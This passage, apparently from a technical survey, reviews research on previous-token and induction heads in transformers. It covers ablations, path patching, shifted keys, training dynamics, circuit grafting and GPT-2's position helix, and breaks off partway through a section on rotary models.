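The closest measurement to the two-layer case comes from masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions* (July 2026), Catruna and Radoi trained attention-only transformers of this kind with two or three layers. Each layer had 16 heads of 32 dimensions, the residual stream had 512 dimensions, and the vocabulary was GPT-2's plus a mask token.

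Each model developed a dominant previous-token head and a dominant next-token head in the first layer, and induction heads in the second. The token to predict is hidden, and every hidden position has the same mask embedding, so an induction head cannot build a useful query from the current token. It has to use what the first-layer heads wrote at that position. An induction head that uses the left context matches "preceded by X" at the mask with "preceded by X" at the earlier copy.

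To measure this match, Catruna and Radoi first removed layer normalisation by replacing its variable scaling with a constant and briefly retraining the models. The attention score then splits exactly into terms, each with one component supplying the query and one supplying the key. The components are the token embedding, the position vector and the output of each first-layer head.

Across all the induction heads selected in six models, the expected term, in which a head's own previous-token or next-token head supplied both sides, contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Softmax exponentiates the score, so a contribution of 2.4 multiplies a position's unnormalized weight by 11, 2.7 by 15, and 8.3 by about 4,000. The expected term is therefore always the largest, but in the weakest heads it could be only slightly larger than the next.

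These numbers measure the score at the correct position. They don't show how much each term differs between that position and the others, and that difference determines the attention. The heads gave the correct position between 25% and 70% of their attention, compared with about 3% for the next-best head in the layer, so they could read the marks well enough to find the right position, though they also attended to others.

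Catruna and Radoi also tested a readout from weights alone, though for an induction head's OV circuit instead of a previous-token head's. The circuit gave the copied token the highest output score in the full vocabulary for about one in five tokens. The head has only 32 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens, so a poor result on such a strict test is unsurprising. The circuit can still help because it generally raises the copied token's score, even when another token scores higher.

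The same study includes an experiment that could well be adapted to the previous token, though nobody seems to have done so. Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe to predict what fraction of the whole text was masked. It failed on the embeddings but explained 82–91% of the variation after the first attention layer. They then copied the direction for this fraction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one. The model's predictions became less certain, on average by about 40% of the full difference between the two texts, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. This shows that the model uses what the probe found. They also trained matching left-to-right models, but split the attention scores only for the diffusion models.

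### Two directions that induction depends on

If a few directions held everything an induction head needs, deleting them should stop induction and leave the rest of the model mostly intact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes a search for such directions in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Wang first used the weights to find the ten directions that all the attention heads, together with the embedding and output matrices, read from and write to most strongly. Wang then chose the two that carried the most position information relative to token information.

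The test used 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the model's average loss on the first block minus its average loss on the second. Wang removed the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the output, and did the same with the two directions along which activations vary most. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each removal destroyed and the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

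| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of greatest variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the gain in any of these models. But deleting Wang's directions damaged much more than induction. Even an increase of 1.3 nats in loss means the model gives the right token less than a third of its former probability, on a geometric average. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models could hardly predict text at all after the deletion.

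The experiment also can't show where the previous token's identity is stored, because Wang chose directions that carry position and little token information. Two dimensions would also be far too few to distinguish 50,000 tokens. In GPT-2, deleting these directions may prevent heads from finding the previous position in the first place. Pythia uses rotary encoding, so the damage there probably has another cause.

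A larger subspace is a more plausible place for the marks. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) looks for a "bridge subspace" that connects the output of earlier heads to the attention of later ones. It has 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's width in other models. Removing it from the attention calculation greatly reduced accuracy, while removing everything else caused only a mild loss. The second test shows that the subspace holds most of what the later heads need, which deleting the subspace alone would not show. Neither test shows what part of that is the previous token.

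### Models whose one-back rule is code

A model can also be constrained from the start to keep its records separate. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers under constraints that allow an exact translation into Python. The residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own coordinates. Every head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, attends to exactly one position, and writes its result as a new variable.

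The simplest example is a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. It reads alternating letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and has to output the number that followed the final letter when it last appeared. The task uses four letters and four numbers, in sequences of at most 10 tokens. The residual stream holds four variables with 10 possible values each: the token, the position and the outputs of the two heads.

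The trained model made no errors on new sequences. In its code, the first head compares only positions. From position 2 onward, it attends to the previous position and copies the token there. The second head attends to a number whose copied token matches the current letter. All four kinds of clean readout succeed here because the previous token has its own 10 coordinates, where no other variable can interfere with it.

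The code also shows that the first head attends from position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8, an exception that an average attention score could hide. This is probably harmless, because with a start token at position 0, position 9 can only hold the final letter, and the second head uses the marks at numbers.

Friedman and colleagues trained programs under these constraints for seven small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and reached more than 99% accuracy on five of them. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The trained programs also tended to be larger than necessary. A person can write a solution with two layers and one head for sorting or for reversing a sequence, but the best trained programs used three layers and eight heads.

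Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training process. For many of the tasks, they could write a perfect program within the constraints, but training failed to find it. Some of the choices are discrete, such as which variable a head reads, and gradient descent can only handle these through a smooth approximation.

The stream's width is another problem. It must have (2 + L × H) × k coordinates for L layers with H heads each and variables with k values. With two layers of 12 heads and one value for each of 50,000 tokens, that would be 1.3 million coordinates. For natural language, Friedman and colleagues instead described each word by several variables with 32 values each. On a task of finding names of people, places and organisations, the resulting program did better than their ordinary transformer, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 76.1 against 70.5.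 One of its heads copied a variable from the previous word, which helped identify a place name after "at" or "in".

Researchers can also leave the model unconstrained and extract approximate rules afterwards. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head's output as a weighted sum of patterns in the input, each of which raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the rules depend on features already extracted from the model, so errors in those features carry over into the rules.

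## Experiments that remove, replace or freeze the previous-token head

Researchers test whether a model relies on its previous-token head by removing the head from a trained model, building its function into the architecture, or freezing part of the circuit while training the rest.

In Fittschen and colleagues' 12-layer model, the induction head L5H8 normally gives 0.70 of its attention to the correct position on repeated random tokens. About 53% of its key comes through the previous-token head L1H8 and 35% through L4H9. When the researchers set the output of both L1H8 and L4H9 to zero, L5H8's attention to the correct position fell to 0.01.

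### Redundant heads

Removing a single previous-token head can do much less damage, because other heads may supply the same information. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, a 64-dimensional stream and rotary encoding. Each training sequence has five items: an image, its label, another image, its label, and then one of the two images again. The model has to output the repeated image's label, which it must find in the context because labels change between sequences. It reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

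Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads in the first layer (Heads 1, 2 and 5) from their attention patterns. They then removed groups of first-layer heads in two ways. In one, they kept the second layer's attention patterns from an intact run, so the removal affected what the second layer copied but not which tokens it attended to. In the other, they kept the second layer's values instead, so the removal affected only which tokens it attended to.

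| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The three previous-token heads clearly affect where the second layer attends but hardly affect what it copies. Even without them, the second layer found the right label more often than it would by chance. Only an attention head can move information about an image to its label's position, so the other five heads must supply some of it.

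In the first column of results, removing five heads hurt accuracy more than removing all eight, reducing it to 34% rather than 55%. The previous-token heads' output seems to interfere when the second layer copies a label and the other heads aren't there to compensate, as Singh and colleagues also suspect. Such interference is to be expected in a stream of only 64 dimensions, where information about previous tokens has few dimensions to itself.

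To find out which heads work together, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one head in the second layer and then removed first-layer heads one at a time. Only the loss of Head 2 had a strong effect. When they instead kept just one head in each layer, with the second layer's values intact, several pairs did better than 50%:

- First-layer Head 1 supported second-layer Head 3.
- First-layer Head 2 supported second-layer Heads 1, 2 and 3.
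- First-layer Head 5 supported second-layer Heads 1 and 3.

The best pair, first-layer Head 2 and second-layer Head 3, reached 90% on its own. Each previous-token head can therefore support at least one strong induction head, and an induction head can use several previous-token heads. For comparison, Singh and colleagues computed composition scores from the weights. These also identified Head 2 but were much noisier overall.

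The induction heads are redundant as well. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, although the model could reach 98% with that head alone. So if removing a head has little effect, it may only mean that other heads can do the same job. Singh and colleagues used very short sequences, though, and their previous-token heads only had to attend from a label to its image, so redundancy may differ in models that process ordinary text.

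### How much of the induction head's key comes from the previous-token head

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) tested the standard account of induction on ordinary web text. Its two-layer attention-only model has eight heads per layer and keeps position out of the residual stream. Head 0.0 in the first layer is the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 in the second layer are induction heads.

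Path patching starts with a claim about which routes through the model matter. The researchers run the model on one text but feed an unrelated text into every other route. If the claim is right, the loss on each token should stay the same. They score the claim as

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss) / (average change when the induction heads receive only the unrelated text)

Increases and decreases in loss both count as changes. A score of 100% means the remaining routes reproduce the model's loss on every token, and 0% means the claim is no better than ignoring the induction heads.

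| Information the induction heads receive from the real text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Keys only from the previous-token head; queries and values intact | 53.3% |
| Keys only from the previous token, through any first-layer head; queries and values intact | 55.8% |
| Keys from the previous token and queries from the current token; values intact | 52.5% |
| Keys and queries from a window of three tokens; values intact | 59.5% |
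| The standard account for keys, queries and values together | 28.2% |
| The final version, with wider windows and more sources for head 1.5's keys | 73.5% |

By this measure, the previous-token head alone explains a little over half of the effect. Letting the other first-layer heads pass on the previous token adds little. Information from slightly further back adds more, and another first-layer head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens. This fits Farrell's findings about a look-back-two head in a similar model.

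The largest gap arose instead because head 1.5 also raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur in a text, such as names, whatever came before them. To do this, it has to read the attended token itself, which a pure induction head's key would ignore. Adding that information for head 1.5 raised the proportion explained from 55.2% to 73.5%, so part of what the simple account left unexplained was not induction.

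The percentages can't be read as shares of the key. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that the method tests whether a set of routes is sufficient, so a redundant head can look unnecessary. The unrelated text also adds misleading information to the routes under test, whereas a cleaner removal would leave them empty.

Causal scrubbing, a more general method, gave a better result for the same kind of model. Keys built only from the previous-token head's copy of the preceding token preserved 79% of the induction heads' benefit, even with attention weights from an unrelated text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 79% is based on average losses over selected tokens, and averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel out.

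### Building the shift into the keys

If induction needs a previous-token head only to move information one position forward, a model with this shift built in should be able to perform induction without the head.

This was the purpose of the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues introduced under the name "smeared keys". Each head has one trainable number, a, which sets the proportions of the blend:

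new k_j = σ(a) k_j + (1 − σ(a)) k_{j−1}

The function σ turns a into a proportion between 0 and 1. Suppose the text is A B C A, the embeddings are orthonormal, and the QK circuit compares tokens directly. The final A then gives these scores:

| Position | Token | σ(a) near 1 (ordinary key) | σ(a) = 0.5 | σ(a) near 0 (shifted key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
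| 3 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a shifted key, the head attends only to B. The value at that position still comes from B alone, so the head copies the right token.

This change was enough to give one-layer models in-context learning. It adds a single number per head and leaves the model's depth and width unchanged, so neither a second round of processing nor extra capacity can explain the result. The result also answers a doubt that Olsson and colleagues raised about their own evidence. In ordinary models, in-context learning appears at about the same time as induction heads, but both might appear because the model has learned to combine layers in general. That explanation can't apply to a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine.

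However, smearing the keys gives the model slightly more than the shift. Because the values are unchanged, the model has little need to keep the copied token separate from the current one. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model could use a shifted token that was poorly separated. Olsson and colleagues also caution that the experiment identifies a minimal mechanism, and that larger models may have other sources of in-context learning.

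Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values:

new k_j = α₁ k_j + α₂ k_{j−1}
new v_j = β₁ v_j + β₂ v_{j−1}

Each head learns its own values for the four numbers. A head performs induction when α₂ and β₁ are large and the other two are small. With the opposite setting, it would find an earlier copy of the current token and return the token before it. A head can't use the value one position later, because at the last position the next token doesn't exist yet.

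Xu and colleagues proved that a single layer of this kind can represent their version of induction exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with needs twice the width and is only approximate, because its first layer doesn't copy the previous token perfectly. In an experiment with 8,000 random tokens, a one-layer model with shifting learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Increasing the ordinary model from two layers to four didn't speed up learning.

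Shifting gave no advantage when the models had to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences. This is a useful control because a general improvement in training should have helped there too. Xu and colleagues also report better performance or faster convergence in language models of up to 19 billion parameters, trained on private data.

Both designs are special cases of a short convolution along the sequence, which mixes each position with a few earlier ones using learned weights. The path-patching results suggest that induction heads also use the tokens two or three places back, which a wider convolution could supply.

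### Holding activations fixed during training

Singh and colleagues studied how the circuit forms, which removing a head from a trained model doesn't show. They fixed parts of the circuit from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and watched how the rest learned.

When Singh and colleagues inserted the weights of a finished first layer, the second layer learned much faster if the first layer came from a model with the same random starting weights than if it came from a model with different ones. Different models write the previous token in different directions, and a new second layer first has to learn to read them. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead, which let them specify what a component does without choosing its weights.

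To fix the previous-token attention, the researchers set one first-layer head's attention weight on the preceding position to 1. To supply the whole first-layer computation, they used two passes. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer first computed its attention patterns from A A 0 B A, where every position except the query holds the token before it (the first position has none and keeps its own). In the second pass, it used these patterns to copy from the original sequence. To fix the second layer's matching, they set the induction head's attention to the right label to 1. To fix its copying, they used its attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's output.

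| Fixed from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Much the same |
| Previous-token attention and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| All matching, including the first layer | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Copying of the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
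| The first layer and copying of the label | Almost smoothly |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: the first layer's record of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. A toy model in which the output is a product of three vectors that all start near zero shows why this produces a plateau. When each vector has reached 1% of its final size, the product has reached only a millionth of its final size, so the loss has barely changed and provides little training signal. If two of the vectors are already correct and the third is at 1%, the product is also at 1%, and the third can improve steadily from the beginning.

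In these experiments, more image classes slowed down the matching but not the copying, and more labels slowed down the copying but not the matching.

One combination is missing from the table. Singh and colleagues inferred that the first layer would also learn smoothly by itself, but they didn't train it with both second-layer parts fixed. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a reason for doubt. They analysed a single attention layer whose only task is to output the previous token, and described its attention matrix with two numbers:

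G = c₁ · (uniform attention) + c₂ · (attention one place back)

With softmax attention, the most probable solution attends almost uniformly until the model has about 300 training sequences, then jumps to the previous-token pattern. At the jump, both solutions are equally good and the ones in between are worse. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the pattern sharpens gradually as the data grows. Models trained in the ordinary way showed the same contrast.

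So the previous-token head may develop abruptly even when the model has nothing else to learn. But the jump that Lavie and colleagues describe occurs as the amount of data increases, not over training time, and their model gets the previous token as an explicit target at every position. In an induction circuit, the head gets only an indirect training signal through the second layer.

### Which part a model learns first

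It would seem natural for a model to learn the first layer first, but the small-scale evidence points the other way.

Bietti and colleagues froze some of the three trainable matrices in their simplified two-layer model with frozen random embeddings for the first 300 training iterations, and used memory recall to track what the others had learned. The second layer's output matrix, which turns the copied character into a prediction, could learn its task while both attention layers were still untrained. The two attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its task. The second layer's key matrix was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix was with the key matrix frozen.

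The output matrix can start learning because untrained attention is nearly uniform, so the second layer copies an average of the whole context. When the model has to predict the character after a trigger that has occurred before, the right answer is always in that average, while other characters may not be. The average gives poor predictions, but it is enough for the matrix to learn which copied vector should promote which character.

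Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps, one on each matrix in this order, can produce the whole circuit. The proof assumes unlimited data and nearly orthogonal vectors. It also prescribes the order of the steps, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would follow that order.

Muşat and colleagues instead derived the order in which the parts of the circuit emerge. They allowed only three numbers in their simplified transformer to change: α for attention from each label to the item before it, β for the second layer's match, and γ for the output. All three start at zero and train at the same time, and each counts as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. For a context with N pairs of items and labels, γ always emerges first, after a time proportional to N. β emerges second and α last, each after a time proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples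 the time the circuit takes to form.

The difference between N and N² comes from the two layers of averaging:

1. Before training, the second layer spreads its attention over 2N+1 positions. The right label makes up about 1/(2N) of what it copies, so the signal for γ is proportional to 1/N.
2. The first layer also averages everything so far. At the right label, only about 1/(2N) of its output is the item that the second layer has to match.
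3. Increasing β raises the right label's score by this small amount, and the score affects an attention weight that is itself only about 1/(2N). The signal for β is therefore proportional to 1/N².
4. Once β and γ are in place, better attention in the first layer directly improves the prediction, and α grows quickly.

So the previous-token head forms last, but the slowest step is learning to match against the faint record that an untrained first layer leaves. Training all 19 numbers that describe the model gave nearly the same result as training just these three, which suggests that the others have little effect.

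The proof makes the match easier to learn than in general by assuming that the query always repeats the last item. The label of that item is then the only label whose average contains the item. If the query repeated an earlier item, the averages for all later labels would contain a trace of it, and the right label would stand out only slightly. Lavie and colleagues add that growth rates of this kind can't distinguish a sudden jump from a fast but continuous change.

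### Heads that survive new embeddings

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether a fully formed circuit can be carried over to a model with a different vocabulary. They trained 12-layer models with 127 million parameters on one dataset, then replaced everything specific to the old tokens (the tokenizer, the token embeddings and the output matrix) and trained the models again on English.

The first dataset was English, German, Turkish, English with each word replaced by its part of speech, or Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial bracket language in which every opening bracket must be closed but brackets of different types may cross. The table shows where heads appeared when the researchers ran the second stage three times from the same model, each time with new embeddings, a new data order and a new tokenizer.

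| First set of data | Previous-token heads in all three runs | Previous-token heads in at least one run | Induction heads in all three runs | Induction heads in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Parts of speech | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| English | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

When training started from random weights, the previous-token heads formed in different positions in each run. The original heads kept their positions and functions when the model had first been trained on English or parts of speech, although some of these runs also developed more previous-token heads.

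A previous-token head can keep working after the change because it relies on the constant that the first MLP layer writes, not on the token. Setting that layer's output to zero lowered L1H8's previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average, which removes all information about individual tokens, left the score at 1.00. The matching is also general, since it depends only on whether two tokens are the same.

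To see which parts were responsible for the benefit, the researchers copied parts of the English-trained model into one with random weights. They also gave the same parts new random weights in the English-trained model. The percentages are shares of the full model's improvement in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, after another 30 million words of training.

| Parts | Share gained by copying them into a random model | Share left after randomising them |
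|---|---|---|
| First layer, including its MLP | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Two previous-token heads alone | 31% | 87% |

Adding the two previous-token heads to the first layer raised the gain by 50 percentage points, twice as much as adding the four induction heads. Some of this increase may be a general benefit of trained weights, because six random heads added 23 points. But randomising only the previous-token heads removed just 13% of the improvement, apparently because the model could replace them quickly while the rest of the circuit was intact.

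Both results fit the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. A ready-made previous-token head gives the second layer a strong record to match against, which removes the slowest step. If the second layer already works, the model quickly learns a missing previous-token head.

The researchers then wrote the circuit into a random model by hand, using statistics from the English-trained model but none of its weights. This gave 102% of the improvement, so the benefit didn't depend on any knowledge of English. The benefit was temporary. After 10 million words of the second stage, the best English-trained model had 45% lower perplexity than a model that started from random weights. After 300 million words, long after the model that started from random weights had formed its own circuit, the difference was about 1%. The study used three runs per setting and a single architecture, and every graft that worked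 well included the whole first layer.

### Where theory and experiment disagree on the order

The models trained on Shuffle-Dyck are a counterexample to the order in which the output forms first, then the match, then the previous-token head. They formed a few previous-token heads in the first stage but no induction heads. In the tasks that Bietti and Muşat studied, the previous token is useful only for induction, so the head doesn't help until the second layer can use it. In brackets or ordinary text, the previous token can help with prediction in other ways. The proved order therefore probably holds for the isolated task but not for language models in general.

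Even in small models, the stages can be hard to tell apart. Bietti and colleagues found that training both attention layers together seemed to work better than training them one after the other, perhaps because improving one layer helps the other. In the small model from *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, both kinds of head formed during the same drop in loss.

Context length may explain why the clamping results also seem to contradict the grafting results. Singh and colleagues gave their model perfect previous-token attention from the start, and it learned hardly any faster. In their five-item sequences, even a head with uniform attention gives the right image a weight of 1/2 at the first label and 1/4 at the second. The second layer therefore has a strong signal from the beginning, and a better head adds little. Fittschen and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, where uniform attention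 leaves the second layer almost nothing to match. Repeating the clamping experiment with longer sequences would test this explanation directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

The order also depends on the architecture. Bietti and colleagues found that their model learned which characters commonly follow each other before it learned induction. Xu and colleagues point out that shifted keys can reverse this order. The heads in their model start with random shifts, and a head whose keys happen to be almost fully shifted can perform some induction before any training, while the model still has to learn from data that "u" usually follows "q".

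## Previous-token heads in full language models

In the two-layer account, the previous-token head sits in the first layer and can read only token embeddings and positions. The clearest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, is L4H11. It sits in the fifth layer, so four attention layers and four MLPs have already written to the residual stream it reads.

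Averaged over many texts, attention is strongest one position back in 69 of the model's 144 heads, including L4H11. Calling many of them "previous-token heads" would be an overstatement, because the preference can be slight. L3H3 gives the previous token about two thirds of its attention, while L4H11 gives it about 99%.

### A helix of positions

GPT-2 small learns 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each. A three-dimensional subspace holds about 90% of their variation, and within it the vectors form a helix, with the first and last positions as outliers. The token embeddings lie mostly outside this subspace, so tokens and positions interfere little when the model adds them.

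Each step along a perfect helix is the same rotation and the same small shift, wherever it starts. GPT-2's learned position embeddings are therefore fairly close to the sinusoids that Elhage and colleagues assumed, so a single rule for looking one token back could work at almost every position.

The model's main previous-token heads don't depend on the exact position vectors, though. In experiments from 2023, replacing the vectors of every ten neighbouring positions with their average left the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 almost unchanged, along with the model's predictions. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. Only a few heads did depend on the exact vectors, including L0H4 and L0H7 in the first layer.

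The later heads must get precise positions from somewhere else, probably from the causal mask, which leaves a trace of position in the output of early heads that spread their attention evenly. If positions were points on a line, the average position such a head attends to would move forward by about half a step with every new token, even within a group of ten identical vectors. The head's output therefore changes from one token to the next.

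One can isolate the position information at any layer by feeding in a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector. Any remaining variation along the sequence must reflect position. After the first layer, this variation forms another helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the first (the two subspaces differ by angles of 8 to 10 degrees) but with a different shape. Later heads read this second helix.

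### Finding the previous token by elimination

The obvious query for a helix, one that points at the previous position, would give that position and its neighbours almost the same score, because neighbouring points on the helix are so close together. If a full turn took 200 positions and the target scored 1, the positions on either side of it would score 0.9995.

L2H2 seems to use a query that points along the helix instead, so that scores rise steadily towards later positions. In the same example, neighbouring scores near the target would then differ by 0.031, about 64 times as much. This alone would favour the latest position in the text, but two further effects correct for that:

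1. The position part of the score rises towards later tokens in the neighbourhood of the current one.
2. The causal mask removes all future positions, which leaves the current token with the highest score.
3. The head gives a lower score to any token that resembles the current one. This removes the current token itself.
4. The previous token is now the latest position left, so it gets the most attention.

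The table shows the effect with made-up numbers. Scores rise by 1.1 per position, and the head subtracts 5 from the score of the current token.

| Distance back | Position score | Attention without the penalty | Attention with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the current token) | 0 | 67% | 1% |
| 1 (the previous token) | −1.1 | 22% | 66% |
| 2 | −2.2 | 7% | 22% |
| 3 | −3.3 | 2% | 7% |

Without the penalty, the attention pattern is the same as ALiBi's. With it, the previous token's share of attention is close to the two thirds it gets in L3H3. That share could reach 99% if scores rose by about 4.6 per position and the penalty grew to 12 or more.

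Six early heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) show this combination of rising scores and a low score for the current token. The low score also explains why these heads characteristically make a mistake when the same word occurs twice in a row: they give the previous token a low score too.

In L4H11, by contrast, the score has a peak exactly one position back. The proposed explanation is that L4H11 combines the six earlier heads' rough outputs into a precise signal. Two interventions support this. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, while doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect. Preventing every fifth position from attending to the one before it in the first four layers disrupts L4H11, even though the original position vectors are intact. This second intervention also removes token information, so it doesn't show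 exactly what L4H11 reads from the earlier heads.

A first-layer head could use some of this mechanism. The original helix, the causal mask and the token embeddings are enough to produce rising scores and a penalty on the current token. But the head cannot use the second helix or combine signals from earlier previous-token heads, because both require attention heads in earlier layers. L4H11's method is therefore impossible in the first layer. It also can't support induction in a two-layer attention-only model, because a second-layer head that worked this way would have no later layer to use its output.

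### Turning a turtle into a pirate

L4H11 in GPT-2 works as previous-token heads do in the small-model account. In one test, GPT-2 read a text in which "turtle" followed "ninja". When "ninja" appeared again, the model predicted "turtle" with a probability of 99%.

The experiment then changed L4H11's attention so that the head wrote "preceded by ninja" at the word "pirate" instead of at "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model now gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. The edit changed only the record of which word came before which, not the words themselves or any induction head.

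Without the doubling, the edit made little difference. Later heads probably still received the correct record from the earlier previous-token heads, and L4H11's output had to be large enough to outweigh theirs. Singh and colleagues found the same redundancy in a two-layer model, which has many fewer heads.

### What the first layer of GPT-2 does instead

The evidence for the mechanism above comes mostly from attention patterns on particular texts. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer from its weights alone. They were studying how the model joins the pieces of a split word, such as "Liber" and "tarian", which requires attention to nearby tokens.

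GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector when it computes queries, so the score has six terms instead of four. Writing b for the effect of this bias on the scores, the two extra terms are

b · e(z_j) and b · p_j

each divided by the factor that layer normalisation applies at position j. Neither depends on the current token or its position. The first makes some tokens attractive wherever they occur. In head 7, for example, rare tokens tend to score higher than common ones.

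The second extra term rises almost linearly with j. It does not depend on the current token's position, but combined with the causal mask it favours recent tokens at nearly every point in the text. The position-position term oscillates and also tends to be high for nearby positions. After softmax, the sum of the two position terms concentrates attention on the last few tokens and almost eliminates the oscillation.

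The rising scores of L2H2 therefore have a counterpart in the first layer, but neither position term singles out the position exactly one back. To attend to the previous token, a first-layer head would still have to suppress the current token, whereas head 1 attends mostly to the current token on real text. Its token-token term is highest for identical tokens and ranges from about −50 to over 100, while its position-position term ranges only from about −40 to 0.

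Head 7 comes closer. At position 500 in ordinary text, it attended mainly to the nearest tokens, much as expected from its weights. Its attention also depends on what the tokens are. From "iens", for example, its token-token term is highest for " sap", which completes "sapiens". Its token-token scores identified common two-token sequences better than those of the other 11 first-layer heads. This is the same L0H7 that was affected when the 2023 experiments averaged the position vectors. The closest match to a previous-token head in GPT-2's first layer therefore attends mainly to nearby tokens that belong together, whereas an idealised one would attend one position back whatever the tokens are.

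Kamoda and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the outlier at the end of the helix. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so during training it probably never had to predict what follows the 1,024th, and training did little to give that position a useful vector.

### What L4H11 reads and writes

If L4H11 collects signals from earlier heads, some trace of them should appear in its queries and keys. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) splits all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers into rank-one pieces. The method ties each piece to a feature of the residual stream, and the piece is active only when a sparse autoencoder detects that feature. Each matrix has 6,144 pieces, of which about 32 are active at a time.

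They examined L4H11 on a standard test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". At "went", the head attends to "John", the token before. Two kinds of piece contribute most to that score:

- Two query pieces and two key pieces are active at every token of the sentence except the first. Their four combinations are the four largest contributions.
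- Two other query pieces respond to tokens that follow a name, and they combine with a key piece that responds to names.

Removing the first kind from the weights weakened attention to the previous token at many positions. Removing the second kind had the largest effect on the attention from "went" to "John". So even the cleanest previous-token head in GPT-2 has both a general rule and a separate rule for names, and a previous-token score of 99% doesn't distinguish between the two.

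The special rule is evidence that L4H11 builds on earlier heads. The embedding of "went" doesn't indicate that the word follows a name, so an earlier attention head must have brought that information to "went" before L4H11 could use it in a query.

On the output side, one piece writes something like "follows a name" and another writes something like "follows a name such as John or James". A value piece of the induction head L5H5, in the next layer, reads the first. When Cao and colleagues removed L5H5's query piece for names and its key piece for tokens after names, the head stopped attending from the second "John" to "went".

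This confirms the link between the two heads but does not show how the key identifies which name came before, the information that matters most for induction. In the test sentence, "and" also follows a name, "Mary", so a key that only records "follows a name" cannot explain why the head prefers "went". Cao and colleagues found no separate key piece for "token after John" and suggest that a finer decomposition might reveal one. Their analysis of L4H11 also rests on this one sentence and ignores the layer normalisation between one head's output and the next head's input.

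### Rotary models

Models with rotary encoding don't have a helix to read, but a first-layer head can still attend to the previous token, as the one in Gemma 7B does.

Barbero and colleagues looked for the rotating pairs of coordinates that Gemma's heads use. Each of the 16 heads in a layer has 256 dimensions, or 128 pairs. A pair's contribution to the score can be no larger than the length of its query part times the length of its key part:

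|contribution of pair k| ≤ ‖q^(k)‖ ‖k^(k)‖

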